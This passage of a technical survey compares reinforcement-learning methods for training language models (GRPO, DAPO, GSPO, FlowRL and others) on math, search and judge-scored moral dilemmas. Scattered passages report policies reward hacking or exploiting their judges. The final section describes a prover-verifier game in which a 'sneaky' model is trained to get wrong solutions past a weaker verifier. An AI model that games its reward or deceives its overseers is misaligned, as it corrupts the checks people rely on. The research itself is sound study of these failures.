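Hu and colleagues also object to GRPO's formula for the drift penalty because its gradient can become extremely noisy when sampled text now has a very low probability under the policy but not under the reference model. In the version with group means, they replace the formula with half the squared difference between the policy's and the reference model's log-probabilities. Both versions keep PPO's clipping and its division by response length, so the length bias remains.

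### DAPO

DAPO keeps GRPO's advantage but changes other parts of the algorithm. One change loosens the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28. At 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 is effectively unrestricted because its cap would be 1.08, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Rare tokens often start a different line of reasoning, so the limit holds back exploration. Loosening it to 0.28 raises the rare token's cap to 0.0128, and this small difference compounds. Over ten batches at the limit, the token's probability could grow about 12-fold instead of 6-fold. DAPO leaves the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would let training push tokens' probabilities down to zero.

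Another change divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which is equivalent to setting L to the group's average length. In the example above, every token gets +0.001 or −0.001, whichever response it belongs to. The developers wanted long, good solutions to count fully and long stretches of gibberish to get their full penalty. As written, the formula still makes a token count for less when the prompt's responses are long on average, which leaves some length bias between prompts that Dr. GRPO's constant avoids.

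DAPO also penalizes overlong responses gradually. The penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows to −1 at 20,480, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. Without the gradual penalty, a sound solution that ran slightly over the limit would get the same score as a wrong one.

The last change is a filter that removes prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes it for steering training towards prompts of middling difficulty. If the policy solves a prompt 2% of the time, there is a 72% chance that all 16 rollouts are wrong, so the filter usually discards prompts like this, from which the policy has the most to learn.

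### GSPO

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a fault in how GRPO uses the probability ratio. Weighting by such a ratio corrects for an outdated policy only on average over many samples, but GRPO calculates a separate ratio for every token from a single sample. Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, argue that this mostly adds noise. The noise builds up over long responses and can make training collapse beyond recovery.

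Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole response:

$$\rho_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

This ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and it stays very close to 1. Zheng and colleagues clip it at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above 1. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the upper limit lets the probability of the whole response rise by about 49%. If one token in that response doubles in probability and the others stay the same, the ratio is 1.0007. That is above the limit, so clipping removes the entire response from the update, whereas GRPO would remove only that token.

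GSPO clipped about 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO did, yet it learned faster with the same compute. The benefit was greatest for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. In a model with 30 billion parameters, one update changed about 10% of the subnetworks that the same text activated, so the token ratios varied widely. To train such models with GRPO, the team had to record which subnetworks were active before the update and use the same ones afterward, a step that GSPO did not need.

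In GSPO, clipping may matter more than weighting by the ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared two versions of GSPO that both clipped whole responses, only one of which also used the ratio as a weight. Their learning curves mostly overlapped. This was a preliminary test on mathematics, and both versions left out the division by standard deviation.

GSPO does not fix GRPO's other faults. It uses the same advantage, and its exponent 1/|y| reintroduces division by response length into the gradient. *HISPO* (2026) raises the further objection that GSPO treats an entire chain of thought as one unit. However, Zheng and colleagues offer a variant of GSPO in which tokens can have different advantages, which a process reward would need.

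### What a judge's graded scores change

Dr. GRPO, DAPO and GSPO were tested mainly on mathematics or code, where an answer is usually right or wrong. How the advantages are scaled matters much more when a judge gives graded scores. Suppose a judge gives one group 0.69, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71, and another group 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The same judge might reverse the order in the first group on a second reading, while the second group almost certainly contains a good response and a bad one. The table shows the advantages of the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring rollouts. The middle two get zero in every case.

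| Method | 0.69, 0.70, 0.70, 0.71 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, DAPO, GSPO | ±1.41 | ±1.41 |
| RLOO | ±0.013 | ±0.53 |
| Dr. GRPO | ±0.01 | ±0.40 |
| REINFORCE++ with group means | ±0.05 | ±2.00 |

The REINFORCE++ figures assume a batch containing only these two groups. GRPO, DAPO and GSPO give the judge's noise the same weight as a real difference in quality. In the other methods, the second group counts forty times as much as the first.

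This favours methods that don't divide by the group's standard deviation, but only if a wide spread of scores means a wide spread of quality. The spread may come from the rubric instead. A rubric with two heavily weighted criteria can give scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 to responses that a rubric with twenty lightly weighted criteria would score between 0.6 and 0.7. Without the division, the prompt with the coarse rubric dominates the batch. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model trained with GSPO, lists normalization within groups among its useful techniques and notes that its data collections differ in the scale and variance of their rewards.

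A compromise is to add a larger constant to GRPO's denominator. With a constant of 0.05 instead of a tiny one, the advantages in the example become ±0.18 and ±1.20. Noise then has much less effect, and no group can dominate, however widely its scores spread. The right constant depends on how noisy the judge is.

DAPO's filter also works poorly with graded scores. Its formula counts correct answers, which open-ended tasks don't have. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes the filter as requiring distinct rewards within a group, which a program can check for any kind of score. But four responses rarely get exactly the same continuous score, so this version keeps nearly every group, including the one with scores from 0.69 to 0.71. Exact ties can still occur when the judge gives whole marks or a short rubric allows only a few totals. For finer scores, the program would need to require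 a minimum spread, much larger than the one in StructReward.

The two versions of the filter can give different results even in mathematics. If all the answers are right but one is overlong, DAPO's length penalty makes the rewards differ. The formula in *DAPO* discards this group, but a filter that keeps any group with differing rewards retains it, and the update then depends on length alone. *EFRame* (2025) warns that in groups with only wrong answers, an answer can likewise be favored only because it is shorter.

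### Keeping the rollouts varied

An open-ended task has several good answers, but training on a reward tends to make the policy give only one of them. Suppose the judge gives 0.81 to responses that tell the nurse to report the mistake at once and 0.80 to responses that tell the nurse to give the colleague a day. Whenever a group contains both, reporting gets a positive advantage and waiting gets a negative one. The policy eventually recommends reporting every time. GRPO speeds this up because it magnifies the 0.01 difference.

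DAPO reports a similar loss of variety in mathematics, where the rollouts in some groups became nearly identical, and counters it with a looser upper clipping limit. When a judge scores the responses, the loss of variety reinforces itself. As the responses become more alike, the real differences between their scores shrink while the noise stays the same, so GRPO magnifies differences that are increasingly noise.

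Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, change the goal of training. Instead of maximizing the reward, the policy should give each response a probability that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

Here β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model finds both recommendations equally likely. With β at 15, the value they use, rewards of 0.81 and 0.80 would lead the model to keep giving both answers, the first 54% of the time and the second 46%.

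Nobody can calculate Z directly, because that would take a sum over all possible responses. A small network estimates it from the prompt, and training minimizes the squared gap between the two sides of the equation, written in logarithms:

$$\left(\log Z + \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y) - \beta\,\hat r - \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right)^2$$

Zhu and colleagues divide the log-probabilities by length because long responses otherwise produce unmanageably large gradients. They also weight each rollout by a clipped probability ratio.

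The goal is less of a break with ordinary training than it looks. The distance between the policy and the target, measured as a KL divergence, expands to

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[r] + \log Z$$

Minimizing this is the same as maximizing the average reward minus a drift penalty with a weight of 1/β. The original GRPO also has a drift penalty, but DAPO and Dr. GRPO remove it.

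The protection is weakened further because the r̂ in the formula is the reward after GRPO's normalization within the group. If half the responses in a group score 0.81 and half score 0.80, their normalized rewards are +1 and −1, and the target ratio becomes e³⁰, or about ten trillion to one. Dividing the log-probabilities by length makes the target even more extreme. The policy never gets near it, so the reward term dominates the update. For example, if a response has r̂ = +1 and its tokens are on average 10% more likely than under the reference model, the reward contributes 15 to the gap and the drift from the reference contributes only about 0.1. The update is then close to GRPO's and magnifies noise in the judge's scores in the same way.

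Zhu and colleagues nevertheless report that FlowRL produced substantially more varied rollouts than the methods they compared it with. One possible reason is that GRPO's clipping can stop the update for a token, whereas FlowRL's only caps a rollout's weight, so rare tokens could keep gaining probability under FlowRL. Their tasks were mathematics and code, so the results don't show whether FlowRL preserves different conclusions to a moral question.

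A designer can also adjust the reward itself for variety, for example by dividing it by the rollout's similarity to the rest of its group:

$$r'_i = \frac{r_i}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{sim}(i,j)}$$

Suppose three rollouts recommend reporting at once and one recommends waiting a day, and the judge gives all four 0.8. If the three have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the fourth, their rewards each fall to 0.8/3.0 = 0.27, while the fourth's falls only to 0.8/1.6 = 0.50. GRPO then gives the fourth rollout an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58.

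The same adjustment can reward bad advice for being unusual. If the fourth rollout recommended altering the patient's chart and the judge gave it 0.45, its adjusted reward would be 0.28, still above the other three rollouts' 0.27, and it would get the same advantage of +1.73. The adjustment should therefore apply only to rollouts that the judge scores above a threshold. It should also measure similarity by comparing reasons and conclusions, since a policy can vary its wording without changing its argument.

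### The methods side by side

The table lists each method as its developers first described it. "Group" means the rollouts for one prompt, and "SD" means standard deviation.

| Method | Baseline | Scale | Averaging over tokens | Clipping | Fault it was meant to mend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Running average of rewards | None | Sum | None | – |
| PPO | Critic's prediction at each token | None in the basic formula | Sum in theory, response length in common programs | Each token | Noisy and overly large updates |
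| RLOO | Mean of the other rollouts | None | Sum | None | PPO's cost and complexity |
| GRPO | Group mean | Group SD | Response length | Each token | Cost of the critic |
| Dr. GRPO | Group mean | None | Constant | Each token | Length and difficulty biases |
| REINFORCE++ | Batch mean, or group mean in the version for reasoning | Batch SD | Response length | Each token | Unreliable SD from a small group |
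| DAPO | Group mean | Group SD | Total tokens in the group | Each token, with a looser upper limit | Loss of variety, groups with no signal, poor handling of long responses |
| GSPO | Group mean | Group SD | Response length | Whole response | Noisy token ratios |
| FlowRL | Group mean and a learned estimate of log Z | Group SD, times β | Response length | Caps the weight of the whole response | Loss of variety |

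## Which of these methods works best on open-ended tasks?

Developers tested most of these methods on mathematics and code. Two comparisons from 2026 used tasks scored by a judge instead, one covering moral dilemmas and the other general requests and writing. DAPO scored higher than GRPO in both, but neither comparison establishes that DAPO's answers were better.

### Five methods on moral dilemmas

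In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on MoReBench, the collection of dilemmas with expert-written rubrics. They started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B and an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. They expected FlowRL, a method for keeping a policy's answers varied, to work best because a dilemma can have several defensible answers.

Scoring every rollout with GPT-5 would have been slow and expensive, so they trained a judge with 1.7 billion parameters to imitate it. They collected answers in different styles and with different stances from several models, had GPT-5 mark each answer against the rubric, and trained the small judge on those marks. The reward is

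$$r = \frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j\,m_j}{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j} \;-\; \frac{\sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|\,m_j}{\sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|}$$

where m is 1 if the response does what criterion j describes and 0 if it doesn't. Under the short rubric for the nurse's dilemma, a response that meets the first and third criteria gets (3 + 1)/6 = 0.67. If it also recommends altering the patient's chart, it loses 2/2 = 1 and ends at −0.33, whereas the usual rubric formula gives it half marks. When a rubric has only one negative criterion, that fault costs as much as all the positive criteria together can earn.

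The first number in each table cell is the score of a single answer, and the second is the average over eight answers. Public contains practical dilemmas, and Theory contains the cases whose rubrics follow one ethical theory.

| Method | Public, Qwen | Public, Llama | Theory, Qwen | Theory, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.44 / 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.43 | 0.49 / 0.51 |
| PPO | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.55 / 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.54 |
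| GRPO | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.60 / 0.57 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.64 / 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.70 |
| DAPO | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.74 / 0.76 |

DAPO scored highest in every column, and PPO scored lowest or tied for lowest among the trained policies. Zhang and colleagues conclude that moral reasoning doesn't inherently require methods that preserve diversity, but the table shows only that FlowRL was not the best of the five methods. FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO in every column and REINFORCE++ on Theory. In the averages over eight answers, DAPO led GRPO, which also maximizes reward, by 0.14 to 0.19. It led FlowRL, which tries to spread its answers in proportion to reward, by only 0.06 to 0.12. The details of the algorithms seem to have mattered more than this difference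 in objective.

The scores also don't measure diversity. They are averages over eight answers, so a policy that repeats the same recommendation eight times can score as well as a policy that gives eight different recommendations. Counting the different conclusions among the good answers would have been more informative.

The two numbers in a cell estimate the same quantity, so the differences between them, up to 0.05, come from chance in sampling the answers. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many times they ran each method, so the variation between training runs is unknown. They also don't report the group sizes, how they tuned each method, or how they divided the dilemmas between training and testing.

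### Which judge gave the scores?

Zhang and colleagues do not say whether GPT-5 or the small judge produced the trained policies' scores in the table. They describe GPT-5 as MoReBench's judge and explain that they built the small one because training needs so many verdicts.

The small judge agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on Public and 69% of the time on Theory. Suppose it misjudged 31% of the Theory criteria, and was as likely to miss a criterion the response had met as to credit one it had not. A perfect response would then get 0.69 for the positive criteria and lose 0.31 for the negative ones, for a total of 0.38. Even the untrained models scored more than that. So either GPT-5 scored the Theory answers, or the small judge erred less often on them or mostly in their favour.

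If the judge makes errors in a policy's favour, training will reinforce whatever earns the undeserved credit. The method that raised the reward fastest could then rank first because it exploits the judge most. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, all the policies trained with small judges that didn't reason ended up reward hacking. Scores from GPT-5 would be better evidence, but they wouldn't be independent, since the small judge may have picked up GPT-5's weaknesses by learning from its scores.

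Length could also explain part of DAPO's lead, but Zhang and colleagues report neither the lengths of the answers nor MoReBench's length-adjusted scores.

### Do good moral answers all look alike?

Zhang and colleagues attribute their results to how much high-reward answers vary. They took 500 high-scoring responses per question from MoReBench and from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. They used a small language model to turn each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then plotted the lists in two dimensions. In the six cases they show, the mathematical responses form several separate clusters, while the moral ones fall in a single region. They infer that good moral answers draw on a limited number of appropriate frameworks, so a method that concentrates on one kind of answer loses little.

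The plots are weak evidence for this. The plotting technique, t-SNE, keeps similar responses close together but does not reliably preserve cluster widths or the distances between clusters. The small language model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, processes only the first 256 tokens of a text by default. Unless Zhang and colleagues changed that setting, the recommendation at the end of a long answer had no effect on its position. Answers that open with the same summary of the dilemma would then appear close together even if their recommendations differed.

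They also compare six answers to one dilemma, two each from policies trained with FlowRL, DAPO and REINFORCE++. A brand has sent a fashion blogger an unreleased dress and offers career opportunities for a positive review, but the dress is substandard. All six describe the situation, list the pros and cons of two options, and recommend writing an honest but constructive review and contacting the brand privately.

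The six answers may share a recommendation because the case has an obvious compromise. That compromise doesn't explain their shared layout as well, because someone could reach the same advice from a single argument about honesty. The rubric is a better explanation. MoReBench's largest group of criteria concerns identifying relevant considerations, so listing pros and cons for both sides reliably earns credit. The six answers also come from policies trained on this reward, so their similarity could be a result of the training rather than a reason for its success.

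The experts who argued for opposite conclusions in MoReBench's own test earned similar average scores, which is some evidence that good answers can differ.

A direct test would first check whether an untrained model's high-scoring answers are more alike than its other answers. If they aren't, the clustering comes from the model's own habits. If they are, experts could write good answers in other styles, and low scores for those answers would suggest that the rubric or the judge is causing the clustering. Neither step requires further training.

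FlowRL's two answers have the same layout as the others. Its update is close to GRPO's, so FlowRL may not have produced much variety. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a policy with varied answers would score.

### A judge's scores on general requests

In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a larger set of methods on 2,560 general prompts. A language model wrote three to five criteria for each prompt. Every method used groups of eight rollouts. A 35-billion-parameter model judged the responses in both training and the final tests. The table gives average scores out of 100 across four conversation and writing benchmarks.

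| Method | How the judge compares responses | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Scores each one separately | 52.9 | 35.7 |
| GRPO | Scores each one separately | 54.8 | 38.3 |
| GDPO | Scores each one separately | 55.6 | 38.3 |
| DAPO | Scores each one separately | 56.1 | 39.9 |
| RRC | Compares pairs | 61.8 | 48.0 |
| MatrixReward | Compares pairs on each criterion | 63.0 | 49.8 |

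MatrixReward is a way of building the reward, and it uses GRPO for the update. The judge compares every pair of rollouts on every criterion, and the program records each rollout's share of wins. A criterion gets more weight if it separates the rollouts clearly and doesn't duplicate another criterion. The program then assembles two imaginary responses, one with the group's best result on each criterion and one with the worst. The reward for quality is

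$$r_i = \frac{D_i^-}{D_i^+ + D_i^-}$$

where D⁺ is the distance from rollout i to the best imaginary response and D⁻ is its distance to the worst. A rollout at a distance of 0.2 from the best and 0.6 from the worst gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

The choice of reward mattered more than the choice of training method. DAPO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO differed by at most 3.2 points on the first policy and 4.2 on the second, while replacing GRPO's separate scores with RRC's comparisons added 7.0 points on the first and 9.8 on the second. Replacing the last step of MatrixReward with a weighted average of the same win rates lowered its score from 63.0 to 59.8, a drop as large as the biggest gap between training methods on the first policy.

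However, the gain from comparisons varies widely by benchmark. On Qwen3-8B, RRC beat GRPO by 19.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.9 on Arena-Hard v2, where a judge compares whole responses, but by only 0.4 on WildBench and 1.0 on WritingBench. The same model judged the responses in training, so these policies may have learned to produce responses that it rates higher in side-by-side comparisons. RRC also used about eight times as many judge tokens as DAPO.

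DAPO's lead over GRPO was 1.3 points on one policy and 1.7 on the other, far less than on the moral dilemmas. These gaps could be due to chance, since GRPO's scores on mathematics benchmarks in *GVPO++* (2026) varied by about 0.7 to 2.2 points across ten random seeds. An average over four benchmarks should vary less than a score on one, but Shen and colleagues report only one score for each method and no measure of its variation.

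Dr. GRPO scored below GRPO on both policies, which is surprising because removing the division by the standard deviation should reduce the influence of noise in the judge's scores. The version tested here also changed the averaging over tokens and dropped the drift penalty, and any of the three changes could have caused the lower scores. The penalty may have helped by keeping responses close to text that the judge could assess accurately.

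A method can also do well in its developers' tests and poorly in someone else's. *GOPO* (2026) reports that its method, which replaces the scores in a group with their ranks, reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps on summarization and conversation tasks. But Shen and colleagues found it 1.2 points behind GRPO on one policy and 3.4 behind on the other.

Much of the other recent work on rubrics can't show which method works best because it keeps the training method fixed. For example, *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) trains every policy with Dr. GRPO, so its experiments compare only rewards.

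### Search agents

Comparisons on tasks with checkable answers avoid uncertainty about the judge. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward was 1 if the answer matched the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. Training often collapsed with GRPO but remained stable with REINFORCE and PPO.

The final scores were much closer together than the training curves. The 7-billion-parameter policies answered 43.7% of the questions correctly after REINFORCE, 43.3% after GRPO and 42.2% after PPO. With 3 billion parameters, the figures were 32.8%, 31.5% and 29.7%. The larger PPO policy searched about 2.0 times per question, compared with 1.4 for the other two.

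Xu and colleagues suggest that GRPO's group averages are too noisy for long searches, and that REINFORCE is stable because it has no such baseline. But according to their appendix, both methods sampled five responses per prompt to estimate a baseline, so the cause must be some other difference, perhaps GRPO's division by the standard deviation. PPO sampled only one response per prompt. The settings for PPO and GRPO came from one earlier project, and those for REINFORCE came from another.

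Changing the reward had at least as much effect as changing the method. Xu and colleagues used PPO with a reward that gave partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. The larger policy's accuracy fell from 42.2% to 39.1% because the policy began to leave out answers. The reward did not discourage this, since a missing answer earned 0, the same as a wrong one. Subtracting 0.1 for failing to search and another 0.1 for failing to answer raised accuracy to 42.9%. Accuracy varied by 3.8 points across the three rewards, compared with 1.5 across the three training methods. On the smaller policy, the two ranges were about equal.

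A judge could create the same incentive in an open-ended task if it scored a refusal and a poor argument equally. Under the formula for the moral dilemmas, a blank answer scores 0, which is higher than the score for an answer that meets few positive criteria and commits one serious fault.

### PPO, GRPO and DAPO on an arithmetic game

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and then tested it on four benchmarks that were not used in training.

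| Benchmark | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without its filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| MATH | 23.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
| BBH | 35.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

DAPO led clearly on two benchmarks, but the three methods were within a point of each other on the other two. The version in the table leaves out DAPO's filter, which removes prompts whose answers are all correct or all incorrect. Training with the filter took over 25% more time per step and gave lower accuracy. Lian suggests that the filter may remove the correct responses to a prompt and leave only poor ones to compare. But the filter DAPO's developers described discards whole prompts, so this explanation doesn't fit it.

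The settings within a method also mattered. GRPO did better with groups of four than with groups of two, but increasing the size to eight helped only slightly more. It did best with a drift penalty of 0.0075 or 0.01, and accuracy fell considerably at 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*. A comparison that copies the published value could therefore make GRPO look worse than it is. DAPO avoids this risk because it has no drift penalty. Lian also found that DAPO's averaging over tokens consistently led to longer responses than GRPO's, which makes length a more plausible explanation for DAPO's lead on the moral dilemmas.

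### Imitating only the best answers

Rejection sampling, a much simpler method that trains the policy to imitate only its own correct answers, comes close to GRPO on mathematics. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested a version called RAFT and a variant, RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratios and clipping. They tuned the batch sizes and learning rates for every method. The table gives average accuracy (%) on three benchmarks.

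| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| REINFORCE without uniform groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ finished only 0.2 and 0.8 points behind GRPO, although it ignores every wrong answer. It learned faster at first, but its answers soon lost their variety. Its progress slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO eventually overtook it. Loosening the upper clipping limit, as DAPO does, helped RAFT++ keep more variety and improved its later training on the Llama model. Using probability ratios without clipping did worse than plain RAFT, which conflicts with Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that clipping makes no meaningful difference.

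The last row of the table shows REINFORCE with prompts removed if their answers were all right or all wrong. Xiong and colleagues used rewards of +1 and −1 with no baseline, so when all four answers to a prompt were wrong, REINFORCE made all of them less likely without favouring any alternative. Removing these all-wrong prompts gave the largest improvement in training reward, and dividing by the standard deviation then added little. They conclude that GRPO's main benefit is that it ignores such prompts. But subtracting the mean reward for each prompt's answers also gives all-wrong prompts an advantage of zero, and doing only that didn't improve the reward, so their explanation seems incomplete.

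These results don't show that rejection sampling would work with a judge. When no answer is simply right or wrong, the program would have to keep the highest-scoring response in each group. If all four responses were bad, the policy would still learn to imitate the best of them unless the program also required a minimum score. If the scores of two defensible recommendations differed by 0.01, the policy would learn to imitate only the one that happened to score higher.

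### How far the rankings agree

The table ranks the main methods in each study by their average scores.

| Comparison | Source of the reward | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Small judge with rubrics | DAPO, then FlowRL and REINFORCE++ in either order, GRPO, PPO |
| Shen and colleagues | Larger judge with rubrics | DAPO, GRPO, Dr. GRPO |
| Xu and colleagues | Exact match | REINFORCE, GRPO, PPO |
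| Lian | Arithmetic check | DAPO without its filter, GRPO, PPO |
| Xiong and colleagues | Mathematics check | GRPO, RAFT++, then REINFORCE and PPO in either order |

DAPO beats GRPO in all three studies that include both, and GRPO beats PPO in all four that include both. Most of the gaps are small, and DAPO has a large lead over GRPO only on the moral dilemmas, where the set-up is also the least clear.

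DAPO's looser clipping limit is a more likely cause of its advantage than its filter, given the limit's effect on RAFT++. The filter is an unlikely cause because Lian's version did better without it, and it would remove few groups when a judge gives graded scores. On open-ended tasks, longer responses and the lack of a drift penalty could also raise a judge's scores without improving the answers.

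The comparisons with PPO are hard to interpret because the methods sampled different amounts of text. In the search experiments, GRPO sampled five responses for each prompt and PPO sampled one. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing methods twice, once with the same number of prompts and once with the same number of rollouts. Neither comparison on open-ended tasks does this. The studies also differ in tuning, since Xiong and colleagues searched for good settings for every method, while Xu and colleagues took theirs from earlier work. Singh and colleagues found that doubling the learning rate of an ordinary method could remove most of the apparent gain from a better choice of prompts.

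Model size may also change the ranking. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares eight algorithms on school arithmetic, using shared code and models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and finds that some rankings reverse as the models get larger. The policies in the two open-ended comparisons had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so those rankings may not hold for much larger models.

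The judge is the hardest difference to correct for, because more compute and better tuning can help a policy exploit the judge's flaws. Shen and colleagues used the same judge for training and testing, and Zhang and colleagues may have too. Judge models from several other companies could score the existing policies' answers to unseen dilemmas, and ethicists could rate a sample without knowing which method produced each answer. DAPO's advantage would be much more convincing if it still led by more than 0.1 among answers of similar length.

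## What changes when a model must justify its answer?

On an open-ended task, a judge scores the reasons as well as the recommendation, so the policy learns to justify its answers. What it learns depends on what the justification must achieve. The table distinguishes four requirements, using the example of the 82-year-old patient who may need a blood thinner.

| The justification must | What earns the reward | A cheap way to earn it |
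|---|---|---|
| Be present | Text in the right place | "Several factors matter in this case" |
| Please a judge | Whatever the judge credits | More points, made more confidently |
| Let a reader check the answer | Steps that a reader accepts when they are right and rejects when they are wrong | Steps with mistakes that the reader overlooks |
| Let a reader predict a decision | Clues that point to the decision | Naming the drug and leaving out the risk of bleeding |

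### Reasons that only have to be present

In *CRAFT*, Gajjar and Shah (2026) trained small models to identify the type of traffic on a mobile network from its statistics. They wanted the model to write out its reasoning before answering, so that an engineer could inspect it. Their GRPO reward gave equal weight to the right format, non-trivial reasoning and the correct label. A response in the right format with irrelevant reasoning and the wrong label could therefore earn two thirds of the maximum reward.

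The 2-billion-parameter policy never produced a readable label, so its accuracy was 0%. The same model reached 77% after supervised training on labels alone, but that version also fell to 0% when prompted to reason first. In a typical failure, the model filled the space for reasoning with fragments of its instructions. Each run had at most 12 hours on one graphics card and used four rollouts per prompt, so a larger model or longer training might have done better.

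To remedy this, Gajjar and Shah gave the small models examples to imitate. A model with 31 billion parameters received the network data and the correct label, and wrote reasoning that led from the data to the label. They added the example to the training set if a second copy of the model could recover the label from the data and reasoning alone. The best small model then reached a macro-F1 score (here the average F1 over the four traffic types) of 86.5%, while training with GRPO never exceeded 28%.

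The surviving examples are described as causally informative, which is more than the check can establish. Reasoning that only names the label would pass, and the second copy might have found the label from the data alone. The large model also had the answer before it wrote its reasoning, so the small models learned to reason by imitating after-the-fact justifications.

### Reasons that please a judge

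A judge can demand more than the presence of a rationale, but only if it reads closely. Mahmoud and colleagues found that weak verifiers often credit a rationale that the response never states. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested what happens when a policy is trained only to convince, with a verifier's estimate that the solution is correct as its sole reward. They used models from the GPT-4 family and school arithmetic problems.

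Kirchner and colleagues trained the policy to raise the verifier's scores, and continued until fewer than 20% of its answers were right. They then retrained the verifier on the right and wrong solutions from that run and started again. Accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, and with some later verifiers it had not collapsed after 8,000 training steps. People who checked the solutions became no more accurate from round to round, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that the human study was a pilot with design flaws.

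### A helpful writer and a deceptive one

The main method, a prover-verifier game, trains the verifier against deliberate deception. The prompt assigns the policy, called the prover, either a helpful role, in which it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, or a sneaky role, in which it should get incorrect solutions accepted. The verifier is much weaker than the prover, to stand in for a person supervising a more capable model. In the main experiments, pretraining the verifier took about a thousandth as much computing power as pretraining the prover.

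The game aims at two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept an incorrect solution. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the game has both properties at equilibrium, but the proof lets the prover be any function from problems to solutions, which no real model is. Real training only approaches the two properties, one round at a time:

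1. The starting prover writes correct and incorrect solutions, and the verifier learns to score the correct ones higher. A program determines which are correct by comparing the final answers with known ones.
2. PPO trains the prover in both roles against this verifier. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones.
3. Both models return to their starting parameters. The verifier trains again, with some of the new prover's solutions in its data, so it learns from tricks that fooled the previous version.
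4. A fresh prover trains against the new verifier, and the cycle repeats.

The reward that worked best puts persuasiveness before correctness. Let v be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's solutions to the same problem in the same role. Then

$$R = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } v > 0 \text{ and the answer suits the role} \\ -v & \text{if } v > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } v \le 0 \end{cases}$$

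A correct answer suits the helpful role, and an incorrect one suits the sneaky role. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions:

| Solution | v | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, convincing | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 |

A correct but unconvincing solution earns less than an incorrect but fairly convincing one. Making the reward conditional on correctness would prevent this. Kirchner and colleagues tried a version that rewarded the helpful prover with the verifier's score only for correct answers, and the sneaky prover only for incorrect ones. It gave worse results, in that the sneaky prover did not consistently need more steps to succeed in later rounds. They suspect the two provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the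 mathematics. They also say they may not have tuned this version well.

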